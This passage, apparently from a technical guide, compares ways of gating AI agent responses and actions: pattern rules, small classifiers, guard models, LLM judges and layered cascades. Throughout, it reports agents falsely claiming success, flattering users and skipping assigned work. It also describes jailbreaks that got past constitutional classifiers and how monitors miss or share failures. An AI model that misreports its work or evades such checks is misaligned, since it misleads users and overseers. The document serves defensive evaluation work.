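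Messages that matched only the completion pattern counted as false successes (616), those that matched only the other pattern counted as honest failures (753), and those that matched both or neither counted as ambiguous (361).

A person then labelled 200 of these conversations. The patterns matched the person's labels on 91.5 percent of them, and GPT-5 matched on 83.5 percent. But the 200 included no ambiguous messages, which made up 21 percent of the failures, so the patterns had in effect determined which cases they were tested on. The result is therefore weak evidence that regular expressions do better than a much more capable model.

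The patterns also ran only on tasks that had already failed, an advantage no gate has. If the refund never happened, "your refund has been processed" must be false, so finding the sentence is enough to identify a false claim. A gate checks the response without information about the outcome, and an agent that did make the refund would write the same sentence.

If half of the 8,146 successful conversations ended with such a claim, the completion pattern would flag 4,073 true claims along with the 616 false ones, for a precision of 13 percent.

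### A classifier that adds up words

A small classifier can use much weaker clues than a pattern can. Advani's simplest one combines TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns a text into numbers, with logistic regression, which turns those numbers into a probability. It works as follows:

1. Split the training texts into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Keep up to 30,000 of these terms, ignoring any that occur in only one text.
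2. Count each term in each text and dampen the count, so that a term occurring n times gets 1 + ln n. Three occurrences count as 2.1 instead of 3.
3. Multiply the result by ln((1 + N) / (1 + d)) + 1, where N is the number of training texts and d is the number that contain the term. In 1,000 texts, a term found in 600 gets a factor of about 1.5, and one found in 50 gets about 4. Rare terms therefore count for more. Then scale each text's numbers so that long texts don't dominate.
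4. Learn a weight for each term from the labels. For a new text, multiply each term's number by its weight and add everything up, along with a constant, to get z. The probability of false success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is 50 percent if z is 0 and 77 percent if z is 1.2.
5. Flag the text if the probability exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses.

For tau2-bench, Advani trained the classifier to separate false successes from true ones, as a gate must. A second version fed the same numbers to XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Advani also trained DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, to see whether a larger model would do better.

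A learned classifier combines many terms, so no single phrase decides the result. For XGBoost, the 30 most useful terms, led by "has been" and "successfully", carried only 22 percent of the total importance. But a TF-IDF classifier, like a pattern, ignores unfamiliar words. If "sorted" wasn't in the training data, the classifier can't use its similarity in meaning to "fixed".

### What AUROC measures

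A classifier's coverage and false alarm rate both change with its threshold, so comparing two classifiers at one threshold can mislead. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots coverage against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals a probability:

AUROC = Pr(a random failure scores higher than a random good response)

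AUROC counts a tie between a failure and a good trace as half a correct ranking. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a rule that only flags or doesn't flag, AUROC is (1 + c − f) / 2, where c is coverage and f is the false alarm rate. waitdeadai's completion-claim rule, which flagged 11 of 12 failures and 4 of 7 good traces, would have an AUROC of about 0.67 on those 19 traces.

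AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. That makes it useful for comparing methods, but a classifier with a high AUROC can still have low precision when failures are rare.

### Results on unseen tasks

Advani tested the classifiers in four ways. The easiest used a random split, so the test conversations came from the same tasks and models as the training conversations. The other three kept some models, tasks or domains out of training.

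| Kept out of training | Customer service, logistic regression | Customer service, XGBoost | App tasks, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Domains | 0.70 | 0.67 | Only one domain |

On unseen tasks, XGBoost scored 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for app tasks. DeBERTa did no better, with 0.83 and 0.92. No LLM judge exceeded 0.65 on customer service or 0.54 on app tasks. XGBoost took 1.19 milliseconds per conversation on an ordinary processor, while a judge call took about 4 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long.

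The app-task figures are weak evidence about gates. Advani compared false successes with honest failures in those tasks, so every agent in the test had failed. A judge that correctly marked every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5, so a score of 0.54 doesn't show that the judge was bad. XGBoost's 0.95 shows that it could distinguish agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, but an operator can already do that by reading the status the agent reported. Also, one of the strongest signs of an honest failure was that the agent kept working after its final message, and a gate acting on that message would run too early to detect this.

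The customer-service test measures the right thing, but it also has a weakness. Advani's definition of a false success required a match with the completion pattern, but successful conversations didn't have to match it. A classifier could therefore score well just by relearning the pattern. To check for this, Advani removed the 30 top terms and retrained XGBoost, and AUROC fell by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.92, nearly the same as training on the closing message alone. These results suggest that the classifier probably does more than copy the pattern. A stricter test would drop successful conversations that don't match the pattern, so that false claims are compared only with true ones.

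### What a reviewer would find

Advani also estimated how well the classifier would work as a first screen for human reviewers. Reviewers who read the 10 percent of conversations with the highest XGBoost scores would find 72 percent of the false successes, and half of what they read would be false alarms. With the best judge instead of XGBoost, they would find 13 percent of the false successes.

Those figures probably come from the random split, because joining the published points into a curve gives an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.83 for unseen tasks. The classifier's coverage on new tasks would be lower.

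The judge's 13 percent comes from a different sample, in which almost half of the conversations were false successes, compared with 7 percent in XGBoost's sample. There, even a perfect judge that flags 10 percent of conversations can find only about a fifth of the false successes. At a base rate of 7 percent, the actual judge would still find only roughly 15 percent of them, and its precision would fall from 58 to about 10 percent.

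XGBoost's false alarm rate at that threshold is about 5 percent, so at a base rate of 2 percent only about a fifth of its flags would be correct. Advani recommends using it to choose which responses people should review, not to block responses on its own.

### Why the judges scored so low

Advani tried five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judged the conversations under five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agent didn't have.

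The best result, 0.64, came from Sonnet 4.5 when Advani hid the agent's closing message. Sonnet scored 0.58 with the message included. Adding the task specification didn't raise its best score.

Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Advani compared their scores for false successes, such as an agent claiming to have made a refund it hadn't made, and honest failures, such as an agent admitting it couldn't make the refund. The tasks were equally incomplete, but the judge rated the honest failure worse in 70 to 82 percent of such pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt.

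All five judges date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind today's best models. Their instructions also limited their output to a verdict and a confidence level, so models without built-in reasoning had little room to work through the evidence. A current model that checks each claim against the tool results should do better, but these tests can't show by how much.

### How far the classifiers transfer

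A classifier trained on airline conversations scored only about 0.7 on shop conversations, and one trained on shop conversations did about as badly on airline ones. Much of what each classifier learned was evidently the vocabulary of the business it was trained on.

Logistic regression improves with some labelled examples from the new domain. Adding 50 false successes and 50 honest failures to the training data raised its score from 0.69 to 0.79, and adding 100 of each raised it to 0.83. XGBoost's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with the same examples, apparently because it overfitted the few new cases. Logistic regression, the simpler method, is therefore the better choice for an operator with little data.

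A hundred false successes can be hard to find, because at a base rate of 2 percent someone would have to check about 5,000 responses. The checking is easy if a program can compare claims with a database, but an operator who has such a program could use it as the gate.

Scores were much higher on unseen models, at 0.90 to 0.91 for customer service, but the training data still included other models' attempts at the same tasks. Agents tend to fail some tasks more than others, so a classifier can do well by recognising a hard task from its wording. The fall from 0.94 to 0.83 on unseen tasks suggests that XGBoost was partly doing this. A new model working on new tasks would be a harder test. In the closest result to that, a classifier trained on 2024 models and an earlier version of the benchmark reached at most 0.73 on the newer conversations.

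XGBoost also did poorly on new wording. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, and XGBoost classified 10 of the rewritten conversations as false successes. A confident claim of success on a failed task is a false success, so the classifier was right about those 10 and missed the other 40. Advani instead counts the 10 as errors, reasoning that the classification should not have changed.

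### A judge with no category for the failure

An LLM judge can correctly interpret a new wording and still fail to stop the response. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) analysed conversations between simulated customers and a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee company in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each conversation, and people then read the transcripts to find what the automatic checks had missed.

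In one batch, the checks caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, they caught none of 23 defects. Both samples are small, so the true coverage could be from 6 to 55 percent based on the first result and up to 14 percent based on the second.

The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the shopping cart or the order-confirmation step. But the judge could score only three qualities: whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The judge had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed across all batches.

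Adding categories alone wouldn't have stopped the bad responses, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. It blocked a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The result of zero out of 23 was therefore mostly due to a fault in how the company connected the parts, and is weak evidence of what the judge could detect.

Blocking on every one of the judge's 125 notes would have caused the opposite problem, stopping more than half of the 220 conversations. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the same project and between them found defects in 16. If the 220 conversations had defects at that rate, at most about a third of the notes were correct, unless both people missed many defects.

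The judge also did better on problems visible in a single reply, such as a reply in the wrong language, than on those that required comparing turns. For example, it tended to miss items that the agent had wrongly added to the cart. A judge that scores only the latest reply can't reliably catch such errors, however capable the model is.

Zhang and colleagues use a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to show how far a weak check can understate the number of failures. If the check flags a share q of all responses, the base rate is:

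b = (q − f) / (c − f)

If a check with 22 percent coverage and no false alarms flags 10 percent of responses, the base rate of defects is about 45 percent. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the same flag rate gives a base rate of only 29 percent. If the check flags nothing, as in the second batch, the formula gives zero or less, even though people found 23 defects. An operator therefore has to measure coverage and false alarms on human-labelled responses before using a judge's flags to estimate how often an agent fails.

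### Filters trained on written rules

Some companies train a whole language model as a filter, often called a guard model. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They target misuse, in particular jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. Drift is a different problem, because the user hasn't done anything wrong. The results show what this kind of training can achieve, but not how well it would catch flattery or false success.

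In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but restricts purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and responses for each subject, and software produced many variants by paraphrasing them, translating them and disguising them with known jailbreak methods. The researchers then trained one filter for requests and one for responses on this material and a large collection of harmless text.

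Training the filter on many wordings of the same content addresses the main weakness of a phrase list. More training data and more kinds of variant both improved the results. In a test on disguises that weren't in the training data, the model with filters refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. The researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge with three prompts. With each prompt, it stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and cost more than the trained filters, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

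The filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later public contest still turned up one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions.

A dangerous response can look harmless to a filter that hasn't seen the request. Attackers exploited this by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a filter that examines the request and the response together. It was more robust but used 50 percent more compute.

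To reduce the computation, they put a linear probe in front of it. A probe works like the logistic regression described earlier, but it weighs the model's internal activity instead of word counts. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a larger filter. The combined system used 3.5 percent of the computing power of the older design. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. An operator who rents a model over the internet generally can't see its internal activity, so only the provider can add such a probe.

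In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38 percent, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. Compared with that rebuilt version, refusals fell by about a third, so most of the apparent improvement came from something other than the new design.

A low average can also hide many false alarms for one group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Biologists would have met the earlier blocks far more often than the average user.

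An operator could write a similar constitution for flattery, because the praise appears in the text. This approach would work less well for false claims of success. A language model can generate thousands of ways to say that a refund has gone through, but the filter can't distinguish true claims from false ones unless it also receives the record of what the agent did.

### Distance from a reference response

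Another approach needs no examples of failure. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator stores the embedding of a good response and measures how far each new response is from it, usually by cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Lists that point in unrelated directions have a distance of about 1.

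*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect drift in a customer-support chatbot's responses when attackers plant instructions to change its behaviour. The system measures the distance between each response and a reference written in the intended persona. If the distance exceeds 0.40, it sends the response to a person instead of blocking it, because legitimate responses also vary. The researchers set that limit using 200 pairs of harmless responses.

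The evidence for the method is thin because Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many attacks the distance check caught on its own or how many good responses it flagged. They give results only for the full final stage, which also includes fixed rules and a guard model. Used by itself, that stage cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 71.4 to 38.6 percent and wrongly stopped 6.7 percent of harmless requests. Of the 32 attacks that got past the whole system, 7 had changed the persona too little to cross the distance check's limit.

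One reference is probably too crude for a response gate. A good answer about shipping may be far from a reference about refunds, and "your refund has been processed" will be close to that reference whether or not it is true. The average distance over a week of responses might be more useful for detecting a change in the agent's style, but it wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse.

### The methods side by side

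Rules added less delay than learned models in two studies of attacks on AI systems. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026), fixed rules took 0.1 milliseconds and guard models took roughly 0.8 to 2 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds for patterns and 18 milliseconds for a small classifier that uses embeddings.

Sidik and Rokach also show that a classifier trained on too little data can block harmless actions. They trained a guard model on 273 examples, 95 percent of them actions to block, and it stopped about 22 harmless attempts to write files. They estimate that a reliable version would need 2,000 to 5,000 examples, balanced between actions to block and actions to allow.

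The figures in the table come from different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods. The last two rows are estimates, not measurements.

| | Pattern rules | Small classifiers | Trained guard models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of new wording | Low: 17.5% of new flattery | Moderate on new tasks (AUROC 0.83), weak in a new domain (about 0.7) | High within the trained subject: over 95% of new jailbreak disguises | Not tied to a word list, but older judges scored at most 0.65 on false success |
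| False alarms | 0 to 57% of good responses in small tests | About 5% at 72% coverage | At most about 0.05% of traffic, but more on related subjects | Often unmeasured; the coffee agent's judge raised suspicions in 57% of conversations |
| Delay | 0.1 to 2 milliseconds | 1 to 18 milliseconds | About 0.8 to 2 seconds; almost none for a probe | About 4 seconds |
| Data needed | A few examples of the failure | 50 to 100 false successes and as many honest failures from each new domain, on top of a larger training set | Thousands of examples, which a language model can write | None to start, but labelled responses for testing |
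| Ease of audit | High: the matching phrase is visible | Medium: the weights are visible, but there are thousands | Low: the written rules don't explain a particular verdict | Medium: the judge gives a reason, which may not be the real cause |
| Time to add a new failure | Minutes, plus testing | Hours or days, mostly for labelling | Days or weeks for new data, training and testing | Minutes to change the prompt, plus testing |

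## Do pattern rules add anything to a learned judge?

An operator who can afford an LLM judge might still keep a list of pattern rules, hoping that each check will catch what the other misses. Whether this works depends on how much the two checks' errors overlap.

Suppose the rules miss 40 percent of failures, the judge misses 10 percent, and a response goes out only if both pass it. If the errors are independent, the miss rates multiply, and the pair misses 4 percent. But if the rules catch only blatant failures that the judge also catches, the pair misses 10 percent, the same as the judge alone. Either way, the pair blocks more good responses than the judge alone, because the rules block some that the judge would pass.

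In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that stacking checks helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. The seven safeguards they tested against an adapting attacker did not fail independently.

### A test on 560 dangerous actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between a rule layer of 174 regular expressions and four LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. All of them examined 1,119 actions an agent might propose, such as shell commands and database queries. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions to warn about. Allowing a dangerous action or only warning about it counts as a miss, since the action still runs after a warning.

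The rules probably did better on these proposed actions than similar rules would do on prose replies to users. Nobody had adapted the actions to get past the gates, and an attacker who knew the rules could write commands that none of them match.

The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions:

| Data set | Dangerous actions | Missed by the rules | How the set relates to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
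| Internal | 129 | 6.2% | Yang tuned the rules on it |
| Independent | 344 | 6.1% | The project team wrote it after freezing the rules, then patched the rules for cases they had missed |
| Outside | 87 | 52.9% | Yang built it separately, in areas the rules don't target |
| All | 560 | 13.4% | |

The 52.9 percent miss rate is the best guide to how the rules would perform in new areas, because the outside set is the only one that wasn't used to shape the rules. It covers areas such as cloud accounts and software packages. A second person relabelled its cases without seeing the original labels, and Yang dropped the cases where the labels disagreed, so the rules missed about half of even the clear cases. With only 87 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 64 percent.

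The overall 13.4 percent depends on the mix of sets. If half of an agent's dangerous actions were in unfamiliar areas, the same rules would miss about 30 percent of them.

### How often two checks miss the same action

Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5 percent. If its errors were independent of the rules' errors, both would miss 1.4 percent of the actions (13.4% × 10.5%). Both missed the same 7 actions, or 1.3 percent.

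Haiku also missed 59 actions. Independence predicts that Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1 percent, but both missed 29 actions, or 5.2 percent.

For any two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. φ is about −0.02 for the rules and Opus, and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus.

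Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of dangerous actions that every check in the stack misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates, which for two checks is √(p₁p₂). n is the number of independent checks, each with miss rate g, that would together miss a share P. For two checks, n is 2 if they are independent and 1 if they have equal miss rates and always miss the same actions.

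For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.1. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Adding the rules to Opus was therefore worth about one more independent check, and adding Haiku was worth about a third of one.

The same split appeared in every pairing. Pairing the rules with any one judge gave 1.8 to 2.1 layers, while pairing any two judges gave 1.2 to 1.6. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairing a DeepSeek model that Yang added later with each of the other judges gave 1.3 or 1.4 layers.

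Judges can miss the same actions without sharing a flaw, because some actions are harder to assess. Suppose 21 percent of the actions are hard, and each judge independently misses half of those and none of the others. Each judge then misses 10.5 percent, and both miss about 5.2 percent, as Haiku and Opus did. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap came from shared difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on the method.

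Different things make an action hard for a regular expression and for a language model. The rules miss a command that no pattern covers, even if its danger is obvious to a model, and they catch a command that a pattern does cover, even if a model would misjudge it.

The difference also held when the models changed. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, an older Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5, and flagged 76 harmless ones, compared with 4. The rules and one judge still amounted to 1.8 to 2.4 layers, and two judges to 1.2 to 1.7.

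These results don't prove that the rules and judges err independently. With only 7 joint misses, the true joint miss rate for the rules and Opus could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 percent. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang set a standard for declaring a pair independent, and no pair met it. Every check missed most of the 558 dangerous shell scripts from another research team, and on those scripts the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

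### Most of the benefit came from familiar cases

The table shows, for a stack of the three Anthropic judges, how many dangerous actions an extra check catches that the existing ones miss. This is a more practical measure of usefulness than layer counts, which measure overlap. A judge can also refer an action to a person, and the two columns differ in whether a referral counts as a catch.

| Check added to the three judges | Extra catches if a referral counts as a catch (out of 26 misses) | Extra catches if a referral counts as a miss (out of 32 misses) |
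|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 22 | 28 |
| The 174 rules and an extra pack for cloud systems | 22 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 13 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 2 | 2 |

By this measure, the rules added at least as much as a fourth judge, and they take almost no compute to run. But if referrals count as catches, all 22 extra catches came from the internal and independent sets.

The study's figures for each set imply this, though the study doesn't state it. On the outside set, Opus and GPT-5.5 each missed one dangerous action, Sonnet missed three and Haiku missed four. The rules caught two of Haiku's misses and none of the other models'. The rules and Opus were the pair with the near-perfect layer count. The rules caught 52 of the 58 actions that Opus missed on the first two sets, but not the one it missed on the outside set.

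Opus also did much worse on the familiar sets, missing 12 percent of the dangerous actions there and 1 percent on the outside set. Some of those misses may be disagreements over labels. Yang both wrote the rules and labelled the internal set, according to *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a May report on the software that contains the rules. If Opus only warned about an action that Yang thought a gate should block, that counted as a miss, and rules written with the same idea of danger would tend to catch it. A second person agreed with every label in the outside set. Opus may also have done better on that set because its cases are easier for a language model.

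The rules also raised false alarms on unfamiliar actions. Yang (2026), in a second report titled *AgentTrust*, found that they flagged 13 of the 58 harmless actions in the outside set (22.4 percent). For an operator already using Opus, adding the rules there would have meant more false alarms and no extra catches.

The main result therefore supports the claim that rules can add a lot to a judge on the kinds of cases they were written for, but not the broader claim that rules and judges complement each other. On other cases, rules showed little benefit, though the evidence is thin because the judges missed so few of them.

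### Why a better rule list added nothing

The cloud pack in the table was meant to improve the rules where they did worst. When the rules were evaluated without the judges, the pack reduced their misses from 75 to 56, with 17 of the 19 new catches in the outside set. But it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, and all four judges had already caught each of those 17 actions.

The pack's patterns match fixed signatures, such as a command that makes private storage public. Such commands are easy to write patterns for and easy for a judge to recognise. In Yang's second *AgentTrust* report, the pack raised the share of correct verdicts on held-out cases from 40 to 70 percent for cloud identities and secrets. It made no difference for databases (29 percent), software packages (50 percent) or a set of monitoring commands that included harmless ones resembling attacks (59 percent).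 Opus scored between 78 and 86 percent on those three.

In the hardest cases, a good action and a bad one have identical text. For example, `kubectl get secret` reads a stored password or key. An engineer might run it to find out why a program won't start, and a thief might run it to steal the password. Even a learned judge can tell the two apart only with context, such as the task the agent was given.

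A rule list's own coverage is a poor predictor of what the list will add to a judge. The list of 50 patterns also shows this, since it missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions by itself but caught two that three judges had missed. The result for the new rules comes from one pack with 19 new catches, so it doesn't show that new rules are always redundant.

For an operator who already has a judge, the best source of new rules is the failures it misses. Rules written from a log of all failures will mostly cover those the judge already catches.

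The same applies to responses, where nobody seems to have measured the overlap between rules and a judge. waitdeadai's flattery rule caught 17.5 percent of new examples. If its errors were independent of a judge's, it would catch 17.5 percent of the flattery that the judge missed, so adding it would cut a 10 percent miss rate to about 8 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the rule mostly catches opening compliments, which a judge should find easy.

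### Counting referrals to a person

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang scored every result twice, once counting referred actions as blocked and once counting them as allowed.

GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, which made it easily the best judge. If referrals count as misses, it missed 9.8 percent, about the same as Opus, and as a fourth judge it added 13 catches instead of 21.

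The main comparison held whether or not referrals counted as misses. When they did, the rules combined with one judge came to between 1.9 and 2.1 layers, while two judges came to between 1.2 and 1.4.

The right choice depends on what happens to a referred action. If someone reviews it before it runs, the referral worked. If it waits in a queue that nobody reads, the agent is stuck, and if the software eventually lets the action through, the referral was a miss. Even with a reviewer, an operator should count how many good responses the judge refers.

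### Running the rules first

So far, every check has run on every action. In a cascade, the result of one check determines whether the next one runs. Regular expressions take milliseconds and a judge may take seconds, so running the rules first seems natural.

The first *AgentTrust* report tested this design. If the rules blocked an action, the decision was final. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3, an older model, judged the action, and the software took the more severe of the rules' verdict and the model's.

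| | Rules alone | Rules, then the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed, internal set | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Dangerous actions missed, independent set | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmless actions flagged, internal set | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Harmless actions flagged, independent set | 2.1% | 4.8% |

The judge caught nearly everything that the rules missed, but with more false alarms. The median delay on the independent set was only 8.6 milliseconds, because more than half of its actions were dangerous and the rules blocked most of those before they reached the judge. Actions that reached the judge took about 1.6 seconds on average.

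An ordinary response gate wouldn't save nearly as much. If 2 percent of responses are failures, rules with 60 percent coverage and a 2 percent false alarm rate block about 32 responses in 1,000, and the judge still has to read the other 968. To save more, the operator would have to skip the judge whenever no rule matches, but the lack of a match is poor evidence that a response is good.

The opposite design uses the judge only to confirm what the rules flag. The judge reads 32 responses instead of 1,000 and can clear many false alarms. But any failure the rules miss reaches the user without review, so coverage can't rise above 60 percent. This design suits an operator whose main problem is false alarms.

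In a small pilot in the same report, the judge read only the actions that the rules had marked for a warning or for human review. This kept about 80 percent of the reduction in misses, with about 30 percent of the added false alarms. Most of the rules' misses on the internal set were apparently actions that had matched a rule but been rated too mildly. The reduction in misses is unlikely to hold for new wordings that match no rule.

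In the second *AgentTrust* report, Yang made the judge more cautious by letting it raise a verdict only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, misses on the independent set fell from 6.1 to 0.9 percent, and the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1 percent.

On the outside set, the same design gave the correct verdict about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for the judge alone. The judge could make the rules' verdicts stricter but couldn't withdraw them, so all of the rules' false alarms remained. In unfamiliar areas, an operator should let the judge overrule the rules.

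The system could also turn the judge's verdicts on fixed signatures into new rules. In a simulation that replayed recorded verdicts, this cut the share of actions sent to the judge from 50 to 44 percent. The reduction is modest and was measured mostly on attacks, so it is weak evidence of how large it would be on ordinary traffic.

### Reading only some responses

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a cascade in which a learned model, rather than a regular expression, chose which responses to check. The model, Jev, returns a probability instead of written reasons. It first scored each request to the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Requests scoring 0.9 or more were treated as too risky to answer, and answers to requests scoring below 0.3 went out unchecked. For requests in between, Jev also scored the response, without seeing the request.

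Of 970 test requests, only 79 led to a response check. Jev blocked 13 of those responses, and one of the researchers read them and judged 7 harmful and 6 safe. The response check reduced answers to requests labelled harmful from 47 to 40 out of 720, but it increased refusals of safe requests from 4 to 10 out of 250.

Much of the cascade's apparent benefit came from where the researchers set the thresholds. When they adjusted both the cascade and a filter that scored only the request to refuse 4 percent of the safe requests, the cascade let through 3.9 percent of the harmful ones and the simpler filter let through 4.6 percent. In a separate test, the researchers chose thresholds on 60 percent of the requests and tested them on the rest. The best cascade they found didn't check any responses, and it performed the same as the simpler filter.

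The researchers counted how many responses needed a check but didn't measure the time or money saved. They also didn't test whether a pattern list could select the responses to check.

The system used patterns only to identify refusals, which skipped the response check. It did this with a list of 14 phrases. It classed 196 of the model's original responses as refusals, including any that were empty. The researchers checked only three of these by hand and found one error, where the model had answered a harmless question about pineapples joining political parties. Such an error matters more in a cascade than in an ordinary gate, because a response that contains a refusal phrase but goes on to give harmful help passes unchecked.

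### Stacks that run every check

Other systems with several layers run every automatic check on every response, so they don't save any judge calls. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes Guard, the output filter for a family of Polish language models also called PLLuM. Guard uses regular expressions and word lists to look for slurs, personal data and known jailbreak phrases, and three trained classifiers to look for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. If a classifier flags a response, Guard can prompt the language model to revise its answer or refuse.

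On held-out examples, the classifiers caught 94 percent of harmful texts, 86 percent of erotic ones and 68 percent of aggressive ones. The whole stack was right about 94 percent of the time on 1,600 test items that the developers had never used for training. But Kocoń and colleagues don't report results for the patterns alone or for the stack without them, so the patterns could account for much of that accuracy or almost none of it. Running the same test with the patterns switched off would show how much they add.

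The closest example to a response gate for coding agents is swannysec's *Anti-Laziness Guard*, a set of `Stop` checks for Claude Code. It targets agents that skip assigned work and make excuses for it. It has three layers:

- Regular expressions search the closing message for phrases such as "in the interest of time" and "not worth the complexity". This takes less than a second.
- Haiku reads the same message for problems that may have no fixed wording, such as declaring success too early or leaving skipped work out of the summary. This takes 2 to 3 seconds.
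- A second agent compares the message with task lists, plan files and the session record, which takes 10 to 30 seconds. It runs only if the user has switched it on by creating a particular file.

The first two layers run in parallel on every closing message, and either can block it. The patterns therefore don't reduce the number of calls to Haiku. They can only add blocks, some of which will be false alarms. For example, "for brevity" is on the phrase list, and an agent that has finished everything might write, "For brevity, I've listed only the files that changed."

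The third layer uses the task list, which can reveal that the agent skipped a task it never mentions. Neither a phrase list nor a judge that sees only the closing message can detect this. The user has to decide in advance which sessions get this check, so a suspicious message alone won't trigger it.

swannysec assigns the phrases confidence levels, such as "over 90 percent", but publishes no test results to support them. Because both of the first two layers always run, an operator could measure what the patterns add by logging the two verdicts separately and reading the messages that only the patterns blocked. If most of those turn out to be false alarms, the operator can drop the patterns and keep Haiku.

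## What happens after a response is blocked?

A gate's coverage and false alarm rate describe its decisions, but they don't measure what the user receives after a block, which may be an error, a second version of the response, or nothing. This is usually worse than the original response if the block was a mistake, but if the block was correct, the result depends on what the model does next.

### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

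Around 1 December 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off any reply containing the name "David Mayer" and ended the chat with "I'm unable to produce a response." Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The check seems to have run on responses. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, a request that doesn't contain the name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), found that any question whose answer was his name stopped the chatbot.

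OpenAI said that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection and that it had fixed the error, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. The company didn't describe the tool, but the behaviour fits a list of fixed strings. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that ChatGPT could write the name again by the Tuesday, but that the other five names still made it fail.

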